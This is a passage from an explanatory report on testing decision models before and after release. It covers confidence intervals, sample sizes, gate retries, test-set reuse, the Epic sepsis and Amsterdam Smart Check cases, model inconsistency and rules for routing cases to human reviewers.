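The number of disagreements matters as much as the gain. If version B had been right on 15 extra loans and wrong on none that version A got right, the gain would still be 1.5 points, but the interval would run from 0.7 to 2.3. If version B alone had been right on 90 loans and version A alone on 75, the interval would run from −1.0 to 4.0. The two accuracy figures alone don't show this difference, or that version B got 25 loans wrong that version A got right.

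The lender could have calculated beforehand whether 1,000 loans were enough. Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a true difference *δ*:

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (*ω*² + *σ*_A² / *k*_A + *σ*_B² / *k*_B) / *δ*²

The first factor is about 7.85 if the lender accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *ω*² is the variance between cases of the difference between the two versions, and the other two terms are each version's within-case variance divided by its number of runs. The repayment model has no random output, so only *ω*² remains, which is about 0.065 based on the disagreements. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points would take about 2,260 loans. With 1,000 loans, the lender had less than a 50% chance of detecting it. Miller's example, with a difference of three points and somewhat more disagreement, requires 969 questions,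 so Miller suggests at least 1,000 for new tests.

Repeated runs help more in comparisons than for single scores. Wang analysed many pairs of language models and found that, in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' output usually causes more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models that each get about half the tasks right must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs is significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to 2 to 4.

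This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found about the uncertainty of one model's score, which depends mostly on how hard the sampled problems are. When two similar models answer the same questions, most of that difficulty cancels out, and randomness in their outputs accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty. Repeating the run is therefore worthwhile when the lender compares two versions of its statement reader, but does little to reduce the uncertainty when it checks a single version against a minimum score.

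### What happened when researchers repeated their tests

Khoeurn and colleagues built a system in which five language-model agents answer questions from Korean policy reports, and compared it with a simpler system that searches once and writes an answer. On a correctness scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system led by 0.150 in the first run, but its lead was 0.000 in the second and 0.030 in the third. Three variants of the system scored below the original in the first run and above it in both later runs. When the researchers switched to a different underlying language model, the simpler system scored higher in all three runs, though that difference could also be due to chance.

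A confidence interval would have shown after the first run that the difference might be due to chance, because it already included zero. Repeating the test did not remove every advantage, since the five-agent system's answers were more complete under every way of running and grading it that Khoeurn and colleagues tried.

Single runs also produce unreliable rankings. Potatmitis and colleagues ran each of their combinations of model, method and task 30 times. On one question-answering test, the best reasoning method beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of comparisons between single runs. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking of 16 models, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to tell the two apart. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library based on Miller's methods, reports the same for a third of the gaps on another public leaderboard.

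*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on programming contests and scored them with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. One model, MiniMax-M2, averaged 1,832 points in its first run and 1,483 in its third, on the same eight contests. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 349 points above an opponent should win about 88% of the time. Another model, Kimi K2, varied by only 29 points. The choice of contests had an even larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2,070 in one difficulty division and 948 in another, though much of that gap may be systematic, because the divisions differ in both their problems and their human competitors.

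An average can also hide cases on which the model is very inconsistent. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave GPT-4o 41 data-science questions 100 times each. On medium-difficulty charting tasks and hard prediction tasks, a single run was close to a coin toss between complete success and complete failure. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers used a fairly high temperature.

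Newer models are far more consistent, but they still occasionally fail easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, and the questions within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The paper used these results to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

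The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but met the stricter standard for only 86% of families on average. Small differences between models also became large ones. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 97.8% to 91.2% on single tries and by 92.4% to 63.0% on whole families. On average across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only on some runs. Wording and layout also mattered. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

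Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. Requiring 16 correct answers in a row is also stricter than many uses need. If the lender's statement reader handles one statement per applicant, its single-try accuracy determines how many errors it makes. But if an application includes 12 monthly statements, the model reads each one correctly 97.8% of the time, and errors are independent, about 23% of applications will contain at least one mistake. The lender should therefore test whole applications as well as single statements.

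### Retrying a gate

Chance errors become more harmful when developers can run a gate again after it blocks their version. If a version has probability *q* of passing each independent run, its chance of passing at least once in *r* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*

On a gate like De Jesus's, with 150 questions and a floor of 85%, a system whose true accuracy is a little over 82% has a 20% chance of passing each run. It should fail, but over five runs it has a 67% chance of passing at least once.

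If the developers instead average all five runs, which together cover 750 questions, the system's chance of reaching 85% falls to about 3%. The lender should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, combine their results and record every attempt. A crashed run may need repeating, but a low score is not a reason to discard a run.

These figures assume that each run uses new questions. If the developers reuse the same 150 questions, the runs differ only in the model's random output, and the chance of a lucky pass depends on how close the model's average score on those questions is to the floor. The lender's repayment model would get the same result every time, so its developers would have to change something before a retry could help.

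### Reusing a test set

Each time developers see a test score and adjust the model, they learn something about those particular cases. After many rounds, the model may fit the quirks of the test set and score better there than on new cases. This is overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody trains the model on the test data.

Suppose the lender's developers make 20 small variations of version A, none of them better than A. For any two versions, there are 65 loans out of the 1,000 that one gets right and the other gets wrong, as with versions A and B. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to beat version A by about 1.1 points. If the developers report only that variation, the approver sees a gain that is due to chance.

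*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant can score well on a public leaderboard without any knowledge of the subject. The contestant submits random guesses, keeps the ones that happen to score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. The paper proposes publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise continuing to show the old one. A contestant then learns much less from each submission.

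*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method that limits what developers learn from each test. The software compares a model's score on the developers' own data with its score on the hidden test set. If the two are close, it returns only the score on the developers' data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised tolerance, it returns the test score with random noise added. Each noisy test score uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone, the developers need new test data. In an experiment with meaningless data, where no model could truly do better than 50%, ordinary reuse of the test set produced an apparent accuracy of over 60%, while the new method gave scores close to 50%.

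Both methods give developers less information about what went wrong, which makes it harder to fix. Most lenders will be well served by a simpler arrangement in which developers use one set of cases freely and someone outside the team keeps a second set sealed until a version is ready for its release decision. Kelly and colleagues similarly published 112 of their benchmark's 544 questions and kept the other 432 private.

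Dates can also help show whether developers tuned a system to its test. Khoeurn and colleagues last changed their system's prompts and rules on 14 September 2026 and began drafting the test questions on 28 September, so they could not have tuned the system to those questions. Most developers cannot write a new test for every release, but they can record when they froze the version and how often anyone had used the test before.

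### Pass, fail or collect more evidence

A gate can account for uncertainty by having three outcomes. Before the test, the lender sets the threshold, the confidence level and the largest number of cases it will use. A version passes a rule if the whole confidence interval meets the threshold and fails if the whole interval falls short. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the lender collects more evidence.

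To apply this to the permitted fall in recall, the lender needs to know how the versions' decisions differ for borrowers who repaid. Suppose that, of the 800 who repaid, version B alone approved 10 and version A alone approved 20.

| Result | 95% interval | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: recall 92.5% | 90.5% to 94.1% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Version B: recall 91.3% | 89.1% to 93.0% | At least 90% | Collect more evidence |
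| Version B: recall down 1.25 points | 2.6 points down to 0.1 up | Down by at most 1 point | Collect more evidence |
| Version C: recall 77.5% among the self-employed | 71.2% to 82.7% | At least 88% | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet on FinanceBench: 81.3% | 74% to 87% | At least 85% | Collect more evidence |

Version B met the simple gate's recall floor, but the gate blocked it because its recall had fallen. On this evidence, either result could be wrong. Version C's poor result among the self-employed is clear even with 200 borrowers, because it is far below the floor.

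Maiorano's gate also has three outcomes, but it defines the middle one by fixed percentages of each threshold. The middle zone is therefore equally wide with 59 or 133 test cases, and a score barely above the threshold passes no matter how few cases support it. An interval narrows with more test cases, so a rule based on one works for both small and large tests.

Sometimes a little more evidence is enough. If the FinanceBench score stayed at 81.3%, about 440 questions would show that the system was below 85%. Judging version B's fall in recall would take far more data. If the fall stayed at 1.25 points, the lender would need about 23,000 borrowers who repaid to show that it exceeded the one-point limit. Loans made since version A came into use would not help, because they include only people whom version A approved. The lender could use older loans or accept that its test cannot enforce such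 a small limit.

The lender also has to limit how often it checks the result while collecting evidence. If it checks after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as a 95% interval excludes zero, its chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equally good versions rises from 5% to about 14%. It can avoid this by checking only at the end or by requiring a higher confidence level at each check.

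If the result is still unclear when the lender reaches its maximum number of cases, the lender needs a default chosen beforehand. For high-impact decisions, keeping the old version usually makes sense because its behaviour is better known. But if the old version is causing serious harm, the approver may reasonably release the new one as a recorded exception, with the full interval in the file.

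## Can a model pass its gate and still decide badly in use?

A model can pass its gate on thousands of test cases and still decide badly once it handles real applications. More cases narrow the confidence interval around a score, but they don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. The test cases may differ from live ones, the recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for what the organisation cares about, or a good average score may hide bad decisions about one group.

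*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for six language models that judged how urgently patients needed care. Half of the 50 written cases were emergencies. The models recognised those well but often confused routine appointments with cases that could wait at home. A model that gets 98% of emergencies and 80% of other cases right would score 89% on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 82% in a clinic where one patient in ten is an emergency.

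A poor outcome label is harder to notice. Suppose the lender wants quicker results and counts a loan as repaid once the borrower has made 12 monthly payments. A borrower who defaults in month 15 then counts as a success, and so does one who keeps paying only by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. A model can predict this label accurately and still approve many loans that end badly.

Breaking results down by group helps only if developers choose the right groups. Suppose that, among good applicants in the test set, a new version wrongly refuses 14 of 100 self-employed women, 1 of 100 self-employed men, 16 of 300 employed women and 29 of 300 employed men. The error rate is 7.5% for women, men, the self-employed and employees, so a gate with separate floors for sex and for type of work would pass this version despite the gap between self-employed women and self-employed men.

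### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, a test on patients from outside the developer's own data. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random one who doesn't. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Earlier reports had put its accuracy higher. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) tested it in two county emergency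 departments and found that random alerts would have been about as good at ruling sepsis out.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's tests and these results. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, even though a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Epic's tests also used outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and the model transferred poorly between hospitals.

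Epic released version 2 in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own past patients, using labels based on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires organ failure and suspected infection. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic's own tests of version 2 had found an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the company's.

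Even so, you can't tell much from the AUC about how useful the alerts are. For each health system, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study. They had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. The last column counts those patients as missed.

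| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The model has its best AUC at MetroHealth, but it catches a smaller share of sepsis cases there than in Oregon. The average does not show the missed patients as a group, and no demographic breakdown would find them. The study's audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major problem.

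Most alerts are false because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the study, 41 developed sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them and about 163 of the other 959. On a test set in which half the patients had sepsis, the same model would appear to be right in 78% of its alerts.

The result also depends on what counts as one case. Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and an analysis by hospital stay counts sepsis as detected if any score before its onset is high enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 by hospital stay but 0.62 by individual score, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The figure by stay is relevant to a hospital that keeps a watchlist of patients, but a nurse who has to respond to each alert needs the figure by individual score.

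Version 2's label also has weaknesses. Sepsis-3 infers a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so the study misses any sepsis that nobody treated. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

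### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the screening, because it wanted to run fewer investigations and have a larger share of them find problems.

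The city gave outsiders unusual access. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept officials from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent them test code. The officials ran it on the real data and returned totals.

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

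Lighthouse Reports published results for the original model that show how much a verdict on bias depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

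Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the last. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, correcting one measure generally makes another worse. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

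The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants among past cases worth investigating, and did the opposite among cases not worth investigating. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and problems.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that the method can shift errors onto smaller groups with higher underlying rates. Reweighting may also correct a real harm if the records undercount a group's cases, so developers need to check its effect on each group.

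Smart Check was now ready by the city's own standards. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already asked the city to stop, arguing that the project was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

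In a live pilot in 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications with problems. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The city gives a more favourable account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of performance is more convincing because it is based on published counts, though the city supplied them.

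The city's caution about bias is reasonable. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of the women and 12.3% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.7 to 6.1 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. If both rates were twice as high, the interval would exclude zero.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for live applications, which is a likelier explanation for the rise in investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias reversed.

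In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city went back to relying on its caseworkers.

### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Part of a model's bias and many of its individual decisions can depend on which training records it happened to learn from. Two models that are each right on 90% of the lender's 1,000 test loans could disagree on as many as 200 of them. Versions A and B disagree on 65, so about 6,500 of the lender's 100,000 applicants a year would get a different decision depending on which version the lender used. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

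Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often it happens. They drew many random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each and compared the models' predictions for the same people. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models agree about a person:

SC = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

*B* is the number of models, of which *B*₀ predict one outcome and *B*₁ predict the other. If all 101 models agree, self-consistency is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the decision depends on which model the organisation happened to train.

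One of the datasets, COMPAS, contains criminal records used to predict reoffending. Self-consistency was about 0.5 for nearly a quarter of the people in its test set. Average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a gate that checked only accuracy and group gaps would have missed this inconsistency.

Cooper and colleagues propose making a prediction only when enough models agree. A minimum self-consistency of 0.75 requires agreement from at least 87 of 101 models. On a standard dataset for predicting income, single models were wrong 17% of the time. The combined models were wrong on 8% of the cases they decided, and the error rate among the cases they declined was close to 40%. But someone else has to decide the declined cases, which made up almost half the total in COMPAS. Models with high self-consistency can also be wrong, because they can all make the same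 mistake.

Combining models also removed most of the apparent unfairness between groups in nearly every dataset, including New York and Texas mortgage applications. Much of a single model's bias may therefore come from its particular training sample. This could partly explain Amsterdam's reversal, since the city had only 3,400 training cases and reweighted them between the two tests. Training 100 versions on resampled data would have shown how much the gaps between groups varied.

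### Language models and the same applicant

A language model can treat the same person differently without retraining. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "prompt multiplicity" for prompts that give similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Studies of hiring, complaints, lending and triage have found related problems.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) had models score the same 572 CVs seven times. The shortlist changed by up to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% for GPT-6 Luna, partly because the models used coarse scores that left many candidates tied at the cut-off. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave almost the same results each time. An employer could reduce these changes by using finer scores or averaging scores over several runs.

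*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) presented the same qualifications in several versions of a résumé. Models that were good at identifying stronger candidates did not always make stable decisions when only the presentation changed. Repeating the same input does not test for this sensitivity to wording or layout.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured both group bias and individual inconsistency. Two language models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and incomes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose a remedy. The rate at which they awarded money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3%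 of the time. That is high given that, according to the prompt, companies had awarded money in only 2.6% of past cases.

Some rewrites changed the facts, but decisions were still inconsistent across the rewrites where two independent checkers found no material change. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and income but did not make individual decisions more stable. A lender therefore needs separate tests for group bias and individual consistency.

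The reasons for a decision can be unreliable too. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had small language models assess real mortgage applications and compared their reasons for denial with the lender's. The average overlap (reasons both gave as a share of all reasons either gave) was only 0.21 to 0.40. Changing the neighbourhood from mostly white to mostly minority led the models to add reasons that the lender had mostly not cited, although the effect on overlap was small. A gate that checks only approvals and refusals would not detect this, even though refused applicants need the reasons to know what to fix.

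Models also differ widely in emergency triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best two, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the physician in 61.7% of cases, and GPT-5 Instant did much worse. All the models are now old. The study also treats the physician's choice as correct, so it cannot show whether a model was ever right when the physician was wrong.

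### Comparing a model with the people it replaces

Human decisions are inconsistent too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked in the Pulitzer Center article why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people. Before the pilot, Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city returned to that process when it stopped Smart Check.

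Human inconsistency is a good objection to rejecting a model just because it makes biased or arbitrary decisions, but it does not show that the model is any better. Human and model errors can also have different effects. A person refused by one loan officer may succeed with another, whereas the lender's model will refuse the same application every time.

A fair comparison would have both the model and a caseworker screen every incoming application, with neither seeing the other's result. Each would flag the same number of cases, since otherwise one could find more problems just because more people were investigated. Investigators would then check all the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest, without knowing whether the model or the caseworker had flagged a case. The city could compare how many real problems each found and missed, and how many people each wrongly flagged in every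 group. To compare consistency, it would give some applications to two caseworkers and to several retrained versions of the model.

It is unclear how close Amsterdam came to this. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking applications that the model had already flagged, which is not an independent judgement.

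The pilot was also too small to reliably detect a gap between 15.0% and 12.3%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the city would have needed about 2,500 women and 2,500 men. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken roughly a year, about as long as de Koning asked for. Stopping was still defensible without evidence that the model worked better, because a longer trial would have meant more needless investigations. The city could have continued the comparison as a shadow run, but it would have learned less about the cases only the model flagged.

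For sepsis, the comparison must include patient outcomes. Wong and colleagues found that when version 2 correctly flagged a patient, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors ordered tests or antibiotics, depending on the health system. That leaves time to act, but the study was not designed to show whether the alerts led to earlier treatment or saved lives. Randomly assigning some wards to receive alerts would test this.

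### What a live pilot adds

More offline runs of Smart Check would have estimated its performance more precisely on people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. The pilot showed how many ordinary applicants the model would flag. A shadow run can also show this, but it can't show how people respond to the model.

How staff respond to alerts can decide whether a model is usable. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. A test on stored records can count alerts but cannot show whether overworked staff will act on them.

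A live pilot can also reveal outcomes that the old process never recorded. The lender could approve a random sample of the applicants version B would refuse and see who repays. At the test-set rates, 500 such loans would produce about 137 repayments and 363 defaults. Each default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender's net loss would equal the earnings from about 1,315 repaid loans, and hundreds of borrowers would have debts they could not pay. Sampling only applicants just below the threshold would be better, because more of them would repay and a small change to the model is most likely to change their decisions.

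## Which individual cases should go to a human reviewer?

Once a model version is in use, the organisation has to decide which outputs a person should check. Checking every output is expensive and can add errors, because reviewers make mistakes too. A sensible rule is to send a case to a reviewer only when relying on the model would probably be worse than reviewing the case, given the expense of review and the risk of reviewer mistakes.

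### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for computer systems that can decline to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple form of it for two possible answers. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the system should answer only when one of the answers has a probability above 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.2, the probability must be above 80%.

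Declining is not the end of the matter for a lender, because a reviewer then has to decide and may get it wrong. Suppose the lender's statement reader gives each estimate of an applicant's monthly income a confidence *p*, the probability that the figure is right. A wrong figure costs the lender *E* on average, a review costs *R*, and reviewers get a share *h* of their cases wrong. Accepting the model's figure has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, and review has an expected cost of *R* + *h* × *E*. The lender should therefore review a statement when

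(1 − *p*) × *E* > *R* + *h* × *E*

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *R*/*E* − *h*.

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and reviewers err on 5% of cases. Sending a case to a reviewer then costs $70 on average: $20 for the review and $50 for reviewer errors. Accepting the automated result costs less than that only when confidence is above 93%. At 90% confidence, accepting it costs $100 on average, so a person should review the case. At 95%, accepting it costs $50, so no review is needed.

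The reviewers' error rate affects the threshold much more than the price of a review does. If reviewers err on 15% of cases, the threshold falls to 83%, whereas halving the price of a review moves it by one percentage point. The lender also has to measure *h* on the kind of cases it would send to review. A blurred scan that confuses the model will often confuse a person, so an error rate measured on ordinary statements would make review look better than it is.

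Review costs can differ between cases, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost for each. If a 40-page statement costs $80 to check, its threshold is 87% instead of 93%.

### How much to automate

Suppose the lender receives one statement with each of its 100,000 applications. The reader is right on 90% of them and its confidence is calibrated. It assigns 99% confidence to 40,000 statements, 96% to 20,000, 90% to another 20,000, 80% to 10,000 and 52% to the last 10,000. Each threshold produces a different automation rate, number of errors and cost.

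| Review if confidence is below | Share automated | Error rate among automated cases | Yearly cost if reviewers err on 5% | Yearly cost if reviewers err on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 10.0% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 70% | 90% | 5.8% | $5.9 million | $6.9 million |
| 83% | 80% | 4.0% | $4.6 million | $6.6 million |
| 93% | 60% | 2.0% | $4.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 98% | 40% | 1.0% | $4.6 million | $10.6 million |
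| Review everything | 0% | None automated | $7.0 million | $17.0 million |

The second and third columns trace a curve. As the lender automates more decisions, it has to include less certain cases, and the error rate among the automated decisions rises. Researchers use such curves to compare systems, usually plotting accuracy against the share of cases the system declines to decide. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that if a model learns during training when to decline, developers have to retrain it for every point on the curve.

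The curve also leaves out the reviewers' errors. With a threshold of 93% and a reviewer error rate of 5%, the lender gets 3,200 figures wrong a year, 2,000 of them because of reviewers. If it reviewed everything, it would get 5,000 wrong, because reviewers would also re-read statements on which the model errs only 1% of the time. Reviewers would probably err less than 5% of the time on such easy statements, but they would have to err less than 1% of the time to improve on the model.

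All of this depends on the probabilities being calibrated. Suppose the 40,000 statements marked 99% are right only 90% of the time. They would contain 4,000 errors instead of 400, and reviewing all 40,000 would save $30 per statement, or $1.2 million a year. But the lender would not review any of them, because 99% is above the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

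The probabilities do not have to be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. If the threshold is 93%, a reader that reports 96% when the truth is 99% still leads to the right decision about whether to send the case for review. The lender can therefore check a sample of statements at each confidence level against the applicants' true incomes, and set the threshold at the level where the measured error rate reaches 7%.

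### Learning to defer

People and models find different cases hard, which a single reviewer error rate doesn't reflect. Suppose the model is 90% confident in its reading of two statements. The first has handwritten notes in the margin, and the second mixes wages with transfers between a customer's own accounts. Reviewers get 2% of statements like the first wrong and 12% of those like the second. The expected cost of review is $40 for the first and $140 for the second, compared with $100 for accepting the model's figure, so only the first should go to a person.

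Learning to defer builds this difference into the routing rule. In place of the constant *h*, it uses *h*(*x*), the reviewer's chance of error on a case with features *x*:

(1 − *p*(*x*)) × *E* > *R* + *h*(*x*) × *E*

Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), arguing that a model should account for the errors and biases of the person who receives its difficult cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "ask the expert" as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the model for the correct answer and for choosing "ask the expert" on a case the expert got right. They proved that this training objective is consistent, which roughly means that a flexible enough model with enough data will learn the best division of work. The model can then specialize in cases the expert handles badly,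 and the two together can do better than either alone.

The main obstacle is a lack of data, because the method needs past cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer, and organisations rarely have reviewers' answers for cases they automated. If the lender asked five reviewers to read the same 2,000 statements, it would pay $200,000 and still need to establish the true incomes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) improves the training method for several experts but still assumes that their answers are available and that the mix of cases stays fixed. It also warns that error rates may differ between subgroups and that responsibility becomes unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

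Newer methods learn about the reviewers while the system is running. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test of one such method on small, deliberately degraded pictures labelled by people. The researchers split the labels into three groups, treated each group as an expert and added errors outside that expert's field. One expert, for example, was good at frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The method learned to send pictures to suitable experts, and the experts it chose were substantially more accurate than those chosen by the comparison methods. This is encouraging, but the researchers created the specialisms themselves, and a lender's reviewers may differ much less.

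Reviewers also improve with practice, get tired or leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. It makes sense for most lenders to start with something simpler, such as separate reviewer error rates for four or five types of statement, updated every few months.

### When there are too few reviewers

At a threshold of 93%, 40,000 statements a year go to human review. If the lender has staff for only 20,000, it should review those with the largest expected saving, (1 − *p*) × *E* − *R* − *h* × *E*. With a reviewer error rate of 5%, a review saves $410 at 52% confidence, $130 at 80% and $30 at 90%. The lender should therefore review the 20,000 statements in the two lowest-confidence groups and accept the rest, which is equivalent to a threshold of 83%. The shortage costs the lender $600,000 a year, or $30 for each missing review. Extra staff would be worth up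 to $50 a review.

Each reviewer can also handle only so many cases. A routing system that always chose the best person for each case would send nearly all the hard ones to the best reviewer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) therefore estimates what each reviewer or model is good at while keeping each one's long-run workload within a fixed limit.

A review team that is large enough for a year's cases may still be too small on a particular day. Suppose 160 statements arrive for review on an average working day and reviewers can handle 170. A day with 250 leaves a backlog of 80, which takes eight average days to clear. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this by letting the penalty for sending a case to a person depend on the queue at that moment.

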